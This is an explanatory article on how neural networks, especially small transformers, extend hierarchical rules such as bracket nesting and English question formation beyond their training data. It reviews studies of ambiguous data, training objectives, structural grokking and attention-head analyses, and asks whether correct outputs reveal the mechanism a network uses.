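# How neural networks extend hierarchical rules to new inputs, and whether correct outputs show a correct mechanism

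## What it means for a network to have learned a rule

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word. A training procedure starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a collection of examples (the training data), and adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the errors. The people who build a network choose the examples and the procedure, but not the rule that the trained weights carry out. They find out about that rule, if at all, by studying how the network generalises, meaning what it does with inputs that were not in the training data.

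Many inputs to neural networks have nested structure, such as clauses inside clauses in a sentence or brackets inside brackets in arithmetic and computer code. A network may handle this structure perfectly on inputs like its training examples but fail on longer or more deeply nested ones, or it may turn out to have followed a simpler rule. Researchers have studied this mostly with English sentences and strings of brackets, because they know exactly what the intended rule is in those cases.

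### Training data and the inputs beyond it

Before training a network, developers usually set aside some examples at random to test it on afterwards. These held-out examples are new to the network but come from the same source as the training examples, so they are *in-distribution* (ID). Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). An ID test draws its inputs from P, the probability distribution that generates the training inputs, and an OOD test draws them from a different distribution.

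Inputs can be out of distribution (OOD) in many ways. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, for networks that learn from rewards, that the label OOD does not by itself identify what has changed between training and test. For nested inputs, the usual changes are greater length, deeper nesting, and structures that the experimenters deliberately left out of training. To call any of these OOD, one has to know what the training data contained, which is hard to establish for a large language model because it is trained on so much text. This makes small networks appealing. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a language model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories. These should contain practically no spelling mistakes, so typos in the test stories are OOD almost by construction.

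Good results on an in-distribution (ID) test do not show which rule a network has learned. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) write in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, "Any finite training set is consistent with multiple generalizations." Their example is a learner who sees a blue triangle, hears it called a *blick*, and could take the word to mean "triangle" or "blue object". A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favor one generalization over another when the data do not.

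Engineers meet the same problem in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out ID data. They retrained networks for vision, medical imaging and language, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. Networks with matching ID scores behaved differently on stress tests. They distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Because relying on the marks improves the ID score, one would expect every retrained copy to do so, whereas copies can learn different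 rules when the data don't favour one over another.

### Two rules for one string of brackets

Brackets make this kind of openness exact. Take the string `())(()` and count from left to right.

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| Opening brackets so far, o(j) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far, c(j) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
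| Nesting depth, o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The *nesting depth* at a position is the number of opening brackets up to that point minus the number of closing ones. Now suppose that a network has to label strings true or false. It might learn to check that a string has as many opening as closing brackets (the equal-count rule), or it might learn to check that the string is properly nested, so that every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to close (the nested rule). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, who trained classifiers on data that fit both rules, write the conditions for a string of length n like this:

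- equal-count: o(n) = c(n)
- nested: o(n) = c(n), and also o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The nested rule adds the requirement that the depth never fall below zero. The string `())(()` ends at depth 0, so it passes the equal-count rule. It fails the nested rule because its third character is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket, which takes the depth to −1.

The equal-count rule is a *linear rule*, which depends only on order or counts. A *hierarchical rule* depends on the nested structure of the input, such as which bracket encloses which or which clause a verb belongs to. For example, to turn "The dogs that can swim will bark" into a question, a linear rule would move the first auxiliary verb to the front ("Can the dogs that swim will bark?"), whereas a hierarchical rule would move the auxiliary of the main clause ("Will the dogs that can swim bark?"). Both rules produce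 the same question from "The dogs will bark," so a learner who heard only sentences like this would have no evidence favoring either rule.

For strings of six brackets, we can work out how much such evidence leaves undecided. Of the 64 possible strings, 20 have three brackets of each kind, and only five of those are properly nested. The equal-count rule and the nested rule agree on the 44 strings with unequal counts (false) and on the five nested ones (true), but disagree on the other 15, such as `())(()`. Suppose the training data contain all 49 strings on which the rules agree and none of the others. These are *ambiguous training data*, meaning that two or more candidate rules give the same answers on all of them. A network that labels the 49 correctly has a perfect score however it would label the missing 15, and there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, ways to label those. The equal-count rule makes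 all 15 true, and the nested rule makes them all false. A third rule, that the counts must be equal and the depth must never fall below −1, makes nine of them true and fits the data just as well. Repeating the 49 strings would not help, because the data would still include none of the strings on which the rules disagree. Adding `())(()` with the label "false" would rule out the equal-count rule, but 16,384 ways to label the remaining 14 strings would still fit the data.

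The set of all properly nested strings is a *bracket language*, or Dyck language, after the mathematician Walther von Dyck. Dyck-k has k types of bracket, and Dyck-(k, m) also limits the nesting depth to m. With more than one type, counting is no longer enough to check the nesting. The string `([)]` has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type, and its depth never goes negative, yet the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. To know which closing bracket may come next, one must track the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which computer scientists call the top of the stack.

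In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) work with these languages for two reasons. The languages have the recursive structure and long-distance dependencies found in natural and programming languages, and they are simple enough for people to write down algorithms that solve them. They also allow sharply defined out-of-distribution tests. Suppose there are three bracket types, and the training data include `(){}` and have a maximum depth of two. The string `[]()` counts as in-distribution because its brackets open and close in the same pattern as `(){}`, while `()[]{}` has a new pattern and `(){[{}]}` is nested more deeply than anything in training.

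### Inside a transformer

Most networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind today's chatbots. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or, here, single brackets) and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector already there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes this running vector as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

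An *attention head* is the unit that does the moving, and a layer usually has several side by side. From the vector at each position the head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query q at position t with the key k at each position s and converts the results into *attention weights*, positive numbers that sum to one:

a(t, s) = exp(q_t · k_s / √d) / Σ_r exp(q_t · k_r / √d)

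Here d is the dimension of the queries and keys. The weight is larger when the query and key match more closely. The head then averages the values, weighted by a(t, s), and a final matrix turns this average into the update for position t. In the bracket networks, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

Two layers of this machinery are enough to check whether brackets are correctly nested. Suppose a head in the first layer gives equal weight to every bracket so far, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Its output at position j is then the nesting depth divided by j. For `())(()`, the outputs are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5, 0. The string satisfies the equal-count rule because the final output is zero, but it fails the nested rule because an earlier output, −1/3, is negative. To detect such failures, the feed-forward part of the first layer marks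 each position where the output is negative, and a head in the second layer averages the marks over the whole string. Any result above zero means that the string fails. This design is theoretical, and experiments would have to show whether training ever produces it.

Two tools recur in those experiments. The first is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as nesting depth, from a network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it.

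In an *ablation*, researchers disable part of a network's internal computation and measure how the outputs change. They may set an attention head's output to zero or force its attention weights to be equal. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also describes replacing the output with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to create internal states that never occur in normal operation. Implementation details can change which heads appear important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a correct way of zeroing single heads with a common mistake, zeroing after the network has mixed the heads' outputs. The two resulting lists of the five most important heads have no head in common.

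### Outputs, functions and steps

Someone who says that a network "has learned the nested rule" may be answering any of these questions:

1. Is the output right on the inputs tested?
2. Which function does the network compute over all inputs?
3. By what steps does it compute it?

A function here pairs every possible input with an output, regardless of how the network computes that output. The steps the network uses to compute it are its *mechanism*.

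A test score measures a network's outputs on the strings tested, so identifying the function it computes requires extrapolation. Exhaustive testing is easy for strings of six brackets, but there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 40, and the nested rule has no maximum length. It is more practical to test strings on which the candidate rules disagree. If a network rejects a thousand varied strings like `())(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested, the equal-count rule is no longer a serious candidate. The network might still fail on more deeply nested strings, or follow a rule that nobody thought to list.

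Even complete knowledge of a function doesn't determine which steps a system uses to compute it. One procedure for the nested rule keeps a running depth and answers "false" if the depth ever goes negative or does not end at zero. Another deletes an adjacent pair `()` wherever it finds one and repeats until none is left; the string is properly nested if nothing remains. On `())(()`, the counting procedure stops at the third bracket, while the deleting procedure gets down to `)(` and can go no further. The two procedures give the same answer on every string of every length, so comparing their answers could not distinguish them. But real systems have limits, and a counter that runs out of room fails on deep strings, while a deleting procedure that runs out of steps fails on long ones, even if they are shallow. On short, shallow training strings, the two limited procedures would still give the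 same answers.

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction between three levels of analysis, and writers on neural networks often use his terms. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with bird flight. The *computational* level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution, which for birds means aerodynamics. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate the solution, such as different patterns of flapping and soaring. The *implementational* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as muscles, bones and feathers. For brackets, the nested rule is at the computational level, counting and deleting are rival algorithms for it, and particular heads and weights are the implementation. Two systems may agree at the computational level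 and differ below it, which is why *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that similar behaviour can make two systems look more alike than they are. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also cites a result that the relation between algorithms and the circuits inside a network is many-to-many.

Marr's levels match the three questions only loosely. His computational level includes what a system is for, which has no single answer when the training data are ambiguous, because both rules meet the training objective equally well, whichever one the builders intended. The question about the function is narrower and covers only what the network computes. The question about steps spans the algorithmic and implementational levels, which Ku and colleagues concede are not sharply distinct in neural networks. For example, the head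 that averages +1s and −1s is both a step in an algorithm and a piece of the machinery.

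## English questions and verb agreement

To find out which rule a network learns from ambiguous data, researchers have often trained it to turn statements into questions. From "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait," the network should produce "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" The linear and hierarchical rules agree here, because *does* is the first auxiliary and also belongs to the main clause. The two rules come apart on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move," where a relative clause stands between the subject and its verb:

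- linear rule: "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"
- hierarchical rule: "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

Linguists know this example from Noam Chomsky, who argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would rule out the linear rule, yet all learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that people must have an innate bias towards rules based on structure. Others dispute how rare such sentences are. Experimenters can avoid this uncertainty with a neural network by leaving such sentences out of its training data.

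In a companion task, tense reinflection, the network changes past-tense sentences to the present. *Swam* is the same in the singular and the plural, so the network has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between *swims* and *swim*. Given "My zebra by the yaks swam," a linear rule that matches the verb to the most recent noun yields "My zebra by the yaks swim." The hierarchical rule matches the verb to its subject and yields "My zebra by the yaks swims."

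### Recurrent networks

McCoy and colleagues designed the version of the experiment that most later work reuses. They generated sentences from a small grammar with 75 words and ended each with a token that marked whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. The copying examples included every type of sentence, but the question examples never had a relative clause on the subject, so both rules gave the right answer for every question. The in-distribution (ID) test set had the same restriction. A separate *generalisation set* contained only questions from sentences with a relative clause on the subject, like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing. On this set the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

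Most networks made unrelated mistakes later in the question, such as confusing similar words, so McCoy and colleagues scored only its first word. The first word is enough to tell the rules apart, but scoring it alone is lenient. Nearly all their networks, including those that usually chose the right auxiliary, produced almost no completely correct questions on the generalisation set.

The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal vector after each word. McCoy and colleagues combined three kinds of recurrent unit (the simple recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM) with three kinds of attention, and trained each combination from 100 random initialisations. They also tested two designs meant to favour hierarchy. The ON-LSTM can form an implicit tree as it reads, and the other design, a GRU, processes each sentence along its correct syntax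 tree, supplied by the experimenters. The table gives median scores on the generalisation sets for some of these networks.

| Network | Questions: correct first word | Tense: correct main verb |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, location-based attention | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent network, content-based attention | 64% | 0% |
| LSTM, no attention | 2% | 4% |
| ON-LSTM | 5% | 5% |
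| GRU with correct syntax trees | 99% | 94% |

Two ordinary networks scored zero on tense, although their results on questions alone suggest a bias towards hierarchy. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a general hierarchical bias would show up in both tasks, so the success on questions must have come from something particular to that task, such as which word sequences were common. One factor they found, the GRU's limit of −1 to 1 on its internal values, has no obvious link to syntax. The limit makes it harder for the network to count words and so, perhaps, to keep track of linear order. Removing it lowered the GRU's score on questions from 78% to 54%, and adding a similar limit to an LSTM raised its score from 5% to 43%.

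The GRU with syntax trees was the only network to follow the hierarchical rule on both tasks, and it needed correct trees to do so. With trees that always branched to the right, it scored 5% on questions and 7% on tense. Both it and an ordinary GRU learned either rule well when the training data were unambiguous, so its structure did not force it to follow the hierarchical rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a robust preference for hierarchy may require building syntactic structure into the network.

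### Transformers and longer training

Transformers did no better at first. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small three-layer transformers to form questions, change tense, negate sentences and work out whom *himself* or *herself* refers to. On questions, the transformers' median first-word score over ten runs was 0.03%, the worst of any architecture tested, while the best recurrent network had a median of 32.9%. The transformers also overwhelmingly followed the linear rule on the other three tasks, although they performed best on in-distribution data.

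Petty and Frank used early stopping, a common practice that ends training once scores on held-out in-distribution data no longer improve. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained for 300,000 steps. When early stopping would have ended training, average scores on the generalisation sets were below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With longer training, the mean across random seeds reached about 80%, and several seeds came close to 100%. Murty and colleagues call this late change *structural grokking*, after "grokking", an earlier term for networks beginning to do well on test data long after they have fitted their training data. The training loss had already flattened at around 10,000 steps, so the training curve did not show that a change was still to come. The same delay appeared in a third task, predicting closing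 brackets in strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, when the test strings opened and closed in patterns absent from training.

Generalisation also depended on depth. Murty and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and counted the seeds whose generalisation score ever passed 80%. Most seeds passed at the best intermediate depth, but very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. All depths ended with about the same training loss, so the shallow and deep networks had also learned the training task. Later experimenters who followed Murty and colleagues' settings used six layers for questions and four for tense.

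Murty and colleagues then asked whether anything inside the networks predicted which depth would succeed. Weights grew larger and attention became more concentrated on a few words at every depth, so neither was any help. A measure of tree-like computation did better. If a network builds up a sentence the way a tree does, its vector for a phrase such as *the dogs that do wait* should depend on the phrase itself and hardly at all on the words around it. For a sentence S and a tree T that divides it into phrases p, they add up how far the vectors move when the phrases appear in context:

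SCI(S, T) = Σ_p d(v_p in S, v_p alone)

Here d is a distance based on the angle between the two vectors, and SCI stands for span contextual invariance. A search finds the tree T* that best approximates the network's computation on S. The network's score is the average over sentences of

E_T[SCI(S, T)] − SCI(S, T*)

where E_T is an average over possible trees. The score is high when phrases in the best-fitting tree depend much less on context than phrases in an arbitrary one.

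On both tasks, the depth that generalised best also had the highest score, but the comparison covers only three depths per task. During training, the best-fitting trees moved closer to the correct syntax trees in all the networks, including those that never followed the hierarchical rule. A network's computation can therefore roughly follow the correct tree even when the network moves the wrong auxiliary.

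### What the network has to predict

Petty and Frank's transformers differed from Murty and colleagues' in both training time and training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues compared five objectives in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024). In the example of the walrus and the waiting dogs, the statement, the question marker and the question total 21 tokens, and the last ten are the question.

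- *Language modelling* trains the network to predict every token from the ones before it, so the loss is −Σ log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1}) for i from 1 to 21.
- *Sequence-to-sequence* training uses one network to read the statement and another to write the question, and counts only tokens 12 to 21.
- *Prefix language modelling* also counts only tokens 12 to 21, but uses a single network.
- *Classification* asks only which auxiliary should come first.
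- *Cloze completion* asks the network to fill gaps where auxiliaries might go.

The experiments tested five training objectives on five datasets: English questions, German questions, turning active sentences into passive ones, tense reinflection, and a simplified agreement task in which the network continues "my zebra by the yaks" with a verb. Two of the twenty-five combinations were left out because the objective did not suit the task. Scores on in-distribution data were close to 100% in almost every case. Only language modelling gave high generalisation scores on all five datasets. Averaged over five seeds, it scored roughly 75% on English questions and tense reinflection, and about 100% on German questions and passives. Sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense reinflection, and prefix language modelling did well on passives, but both did much worse on the other datasets.

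These results change the explanation of the earlier failures. Ahuja and colleagues also trained models with the other objectives on questions for 300,000 steps and varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers, so early stopping and poorly chosen depth cannot fully explain the failures. Recurrent networks showed the same pattern. A GRU generalised hierarchically on questions when trained with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training, the objective McCoy and colleagues had used. However, the difference between objectives is not absolute. With 12 layers, prefix language modelling averaged 60% on English questions, and three of its five seeds reached perfect accuracy.

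The high score of sequence-to-sequence training on tense is doubtful for a different reason. In McCoy and colleagues' tense data, the first noun of the sentence is always the subject of the main verb, so a network can score 100% by matching the main verb to the first noun, without using structure. Ahuja and colleagues suspected that the sequence-to-sequence networks did this. The networks' tree-likeness, by Murty and colleagues' measure, stayed low throughout training, and a probe could read each word's grammatical category from their final layer with only 50% accuracy, against 99% for networks trained by language modelling. This evidence is indirect, since neither measurement shows which rule the networks used. But the flaw in the test affects every high score on that generalisation set, including those in Murty and colleagues' experiments, because the set was designed to separate two rules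 and does not rule out the first-noun rule.

For the simplified agreement task, Ahuja and colleagues closed this gap by checking every verb in the sentence. The first-noun rule gets all verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and their language models did substantially better.

### Whether the hierarchical rule is simpler

Why would predicting every word favour hierarchy? Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical account of whole sentences is simpler than a linear one, even though "move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler than its rival. They tested this with probabilistic grammars, which are sets of rules for generating sentences, each rule with a probability. Bayes' theorem ranks a grammar G, given data D, by

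p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

The likelihood p(D | G) measures how well the grammar G fits the data D. The prior p(G) is higher for simpler grammars. With the settings used, each additional category of phrase at least halves the prior.

They wrote two main grammars. The context-free grammar nests phrases inside phrases and makes verbs agree with their subjects. The regular grammar builds sentences from left to right and makes verbs agree with the most recent noun. For comparison, they added a "flat" grammar that lists every sentence type (a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb) in the data, and a "one-state" grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other. The training data contained only sentence types that both main grammars generate, 120 in a diverse dataset and 12 in a small one. In the table, the first two columns of numbers add up to the third, and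 numbers closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Log prior, 120 types | Log likelihood, 120 types | Log posterior, 120 types | Log posterior, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Regular (linear) | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

On the diverse data, the regular grammar fits slightly better than the context-free grammar but does worse overall because it needs 63 rules rather than 38. Transformers trained on the 120 sentence types in this data chose the hierarchically correct main verb almost 100% of the time on new types. On the small dataset, the one-state grammar does best overall, and transformers trained on that data scored about 50%, which shows no preference for either rule.

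The match is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and depends on including the one-state grammar. The hierarchical grammar also scores better than the linear one on the small dataset (−203 against −220), so a learner choosing only between those two should have followed the hierarchical rule both times. On the diverse data, the hierarchical grammar's lead over the linear one shrank from 229 to 67 when Ahuja and colleagues used an automatic search to remove redundancies from the grammars. They present the result as a correlation at Marr's computational level and do not claim that transformers contain such grammars.

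### Which sentences the data contain

The two datasets in that comparison differed in their sentences but not in their objective. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) traced which rule networks applied to questions to the sentences that the networks only had to copy. Some of these were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." Others were *right-branching*, with any extra clause at the end, as in the sentence about the waiting dogs.

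Qin and colleagues kept the ambiguous question examples and changed only the copying examples, training 50 seeds on each version. Every network scored 100% on in-distribution data. None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the data had no centre-embedded sentences, but the networks strongly favoured it when all the copying examples were centre-embedded. Ahuja and colleagues had already found that removing the copying examples altogether sharply lowered scores on questions.

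A network can learn about structure from a sentence it only has to copy, if it is also trained to predict that sentence. To predict *does* in "my walrus that the dogs do see does move," it has to connect the verb to *walrus* across a clause with its own subject. In a right-branching sentence, the verb comes straight after its subject, so the previous word or two is enough. Language modelling trains the network to predict the statement as well as the output, which may be part of why it favours the hierarchical rule. A sequence-to-sequence network can copy the statement without predicting it. This cannot be the complete explanation, because prefix language modelling also has no loss on the statement and still occasionally succeeds.

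The training data are ambiguous about the question rule because they contain no questions formed from centre-embedded sentences. But they do contain evidence that English in general has nested structure, and a network can apply that to questions.

Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Adding 1% of right-branching sentences to otherwise centre-embedded copying data made the hierarchical rule much less likely. With 99% right-branching sentences, networks consistently followed the linear rule. When the last 1% of centre-embedded sentences was removed, they scored about 25%, the level of guessing among four auxiliaries, so they followed neither rule. For tense, where the training examples can be centre-embedded, Qin and colleagues varied the share of such sentences. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching test sentences. By 50%, most seeds succeeded on both kinds of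 test sentence.

Mixed data also made training unstable. Qin and colleagues measured the score on the generalisation set every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes, a quantity known as total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ_t |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

With 150 such measurements over 300,000 steps, a network that climbs once from 0% to 100% and stays there has a total variation of about 0.007, while one that swings by 40 percentage points between every two consecutive measurements has 0.4. Many networks' scores swung widely on the generalisation set while their ID scores stayed flat. The stable networks always ended at 100% or 0% on questions, meaning they applied one rule throughout. With the original question data, all the networks first fell to 0% around the time the training loss levelled off, and some began to rise only later, often unevenly. Qin and colleagues conclude that structural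 grokking comes from competition between the part of the data that favours the linear rule and the part that favours the hierarchical one. They found that without this competition, networks learn one of the rules without delay.

Variety in the data also affected what the networks learned. Qin and colleagues kept the number of centre-embedded copying examples at 50,000 and varied the number of different syntax trees among them. With fewer than five trees, training was stable, but the networks did not learn a general rule. A network that had copied sentences of only one structure applied the hierarchical rule to that structure and similar ones, but came closer to guessing as the test sentences became less similar. This behaviour falls between learning a general rule and memorising a list of sentences. Between 5 and 20 trees, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned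 the hierarchical rule.

### Averages and individual networks

If stable runs end at 0% or 100%, an average over seeds can be misleading. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds for each setting and looked at the whole distribution of scores. The mean score on new questions jumped from near 0% to about 80% once 10% of the copying sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. But at that share, individual networks fell into two groups, one at 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copying sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some seeds learned the linear one.

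Network size changed the shape of the distribution. With the share fixed at 90%, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Six-layer networks split, with most at 100% and some at 0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that three layers are too few to learn either rule consistently. An average score of 70% could occur because each network is inconsistent, or because seven networks in ten follow the hierarchical rule and three follow the linear rule. Ahuja and colleagues' average of about 75% on English questions, from five seeds, could have arisen in either way.

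Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they measured the loss on the new questions, which varies continuously. This suggests that the groups are not an artefact of scoring each answer as right or wrong. Researchers can use such splits to compare the insides of networks that learned different rules from the same data.

### Adding a stack

McCoy and colleagues' successful network needed the correct syntax tree of every sentence. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, asked whether a more general aid, a stack, could replace the trees. A stack is a store in which the last item added is the first one removed, so it is well suited to tracking unfinished clauses or open brackets. DuSell and Cotterell added stacks to simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, and trained them on sentences without trees.

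An ordinary stack either adds an item or removes one, and training by small adjustments cannot work with such all-or-nothing steps. In the simpler of the two designs, the *superposition stack*, the network assigns probabilities to three actions: push (add an item), pop (remove one) and leave the stack unchanged. The new stack is the average of the three results, weighted by these probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the new top item is 0.7 times the pushed vector, plus 0.1 times the item that was second from the top, plus 0.2 times the old top. The *nondeterministic stack* keeps track of many possible sequences of actions at once, so the network doesn't have to settle on one analysis of a sentence while it is still reading. In the transformers, these stacks replace the usual attention in some layers.

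Transformers with nondeterministic stacks generalised best on several of the tasks, which included English and German questions, tense and passives. Getting the entire output right is much harder than getting the first word right. On English questions, one stack-augmented network did so for 32% of the generalisation set on average. Earlier networks typically scored 0%, with the one exception of McCoy and colleagues' network, which was given correct trees and scored 69%. A stack therefore provides a good part of the benefit of correct trees, though more than two thirds of the questions still contain some error.

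The result weakens the case that a network needs ready-made syntax trees to prefer the hierarchical rule, but it does not by itself show that the networks use their stacks to track clauses. The ON-LSTM's design was also suited to nested structure, yet it followed the linear rule on both tasks.

### Two rules in one network

All these experiments classify a network by its outputs: near 100% on the generalisation set, it has the hierarchical rule, and near 0%, the linear one. Ahuja and colleagues looked inside to see whether a network really has only one. Their six-layer transformers contain 48 attention heads. They froze all the weights of a trained network and gave each head a gate that could be open or closed, where a closed gate sets the head's output to zero. A second round of training then searched for a set of open gates that served a chosen purpose, with a penalty for each gate left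 open. They did this in three ways:

- using the original, ambiguous training data
- using 100 sentences from the generalisation set, to look for the hierarchical rule
- rewarding correct answers on the training data and *wrong* answers on sentences from the generalisation set, to look for the linear rule

They applied the searches to a network after 15,000 steps of training, when it scored 30% on the generalisation set. The first search removed about 80% of the heads and left a network that behaved much like the original, scoring 23%. The second found a subset of heads that scored 100%. The third found a subset that scored 0% on the generalisation set but 100% on ID data, as the linear rule would. All three subnetworks used the same weights and differed only in which heads they kept.

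In earlier and later copies of the network, the search first found a linear subnetwork at around 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one at around 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. It could find both for most of the rest of training, so the linear subnetwork did not disappear as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

Two controls suggest that the search found the rules in the trained network rather than constructing them. This was a concern because 48 gates allow about 281 trillion combinations, and the search used examples of the behaviour it was looking for. In networks with random weights, Ahuja and colleagues found that all three searches reached only 25%, the level of guessing. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, a search over 128 different settings never found a linear subnetwork. When the extra examples fit only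 the linear rule, no subset of heads followed the hierarchical rule while keeping its ID accuracy. The searches therefore found a subnetwork for a rule only when that rule fitted all the training data.

The controls do not show what the subnetworks do when the whole network is running. The gates act only on heads, so the two subnetworks share the same feed-forward parts and are not separate. Closing most of the heads also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. A subset of heads that scores 0% on the generalisation set matches the linear rule's output on those sentences, but this does not establish how it selects the auxiliary.

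Even so, the claim that a network "has the hierarchical rule" is narrower than it seemed. If a network scores 100% on the generalisation set, the claim can fairly describe the function it computes on sentences of that kind. It doesn't fully describe what training has put into the weights, because the same weights also support the linear rule when some heads are turned off. For the network that scores 30%, it is unclear which rule to name, because no single rule gives that score and pruning can push the network to either extreme.

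Two competing subnetworks do not explain every intermediate score either. Ahuja and colleagues found both rules in networks with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer. Networks with one head per layer averaged about 70% on the generalisation set, compared with 60% for those with four, but on average the searches found neither rule in them. It is still not known what the one-head networks compute.

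## Bracket classifiers and the attention heads that predict their rule

Ahuja and colleagues found two rules inside one question-forming network by using sentences on which the rules disagree. Anyone who has such sentences can also run the network on them and check its output. Internal evidence would be more useful if it could replace that test, because developers often don't know what unfamiliar inputs a network will receive.

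Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on bracket-string data that fit both the equal-count rule and the nested rule. They then examined the attention heads on in-distribution (ID) strings only, to predict which rule each network would follow on strings of a kind missing from training. The predictions were mostly right, but it was much harder to establish what the heads contribute to the networks' answers.

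### Strings that fit both rules

As before, o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j. The equal-count rule requires o(n) = c(n) for a string of n brackets, and the nested rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Half the training strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. To make a false string, Li and colleagues chose each bracket at random and discarded the string if it had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. No string has more than 40 brackets. The training set contains 200,000 different strings, and they trained each network on all of them five times.

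The out-of-distribution (OOD) test set contains 1,000 strings like `())(()`, which have equal counts but improper nesting. None is longer than the training strings. The true training strings have equal counts and many of the false ones dip below depth zero, but no training string does both. Li and colleagues score by the nested rule, so an OOD accuracy of 100% means that a network answered "false" every time, and 0% means that it answered "true" every time, which is the correct answer under the equal-count rule.

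Each string has a start marker and an end marker. Only the end marker can attend to the whole string, and the network computes the string's label from the end marker's vector.

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of *weight decay* (0, 0.001 or 0.01). Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the training loss. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for each of the 18 combinations of settings, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data.

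### What the networks did with the new strings

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out ID strings. Their results on the OOD strings varied widely, most visibly with depth.

| Layers | Networks | OOD accuracy of exactly 0% | OOD accuracy of 90% or more | Overall pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | Equal-count rule, or a rule about the first bracket |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | Mostly towards the nested rule, with a peak near 90% |
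| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | Spread widely between the two rules |

One layer was too few for the nested rule, probably because a one-layer network would have to work out the nesting depth at every position in a single feed-forward step, after pooling the brackets at the end marker. Comparing the totals is far easier. In the two-layer design described earlier, the first layer works out the nesting depths and the second gathers the results. Two-layer networks leaned towards the nested rule more than three-layer networks did. This resembles the advantage that Murty and colleagues found for networks of intermediate depth on English, but three network depths are too few to establish a trend.

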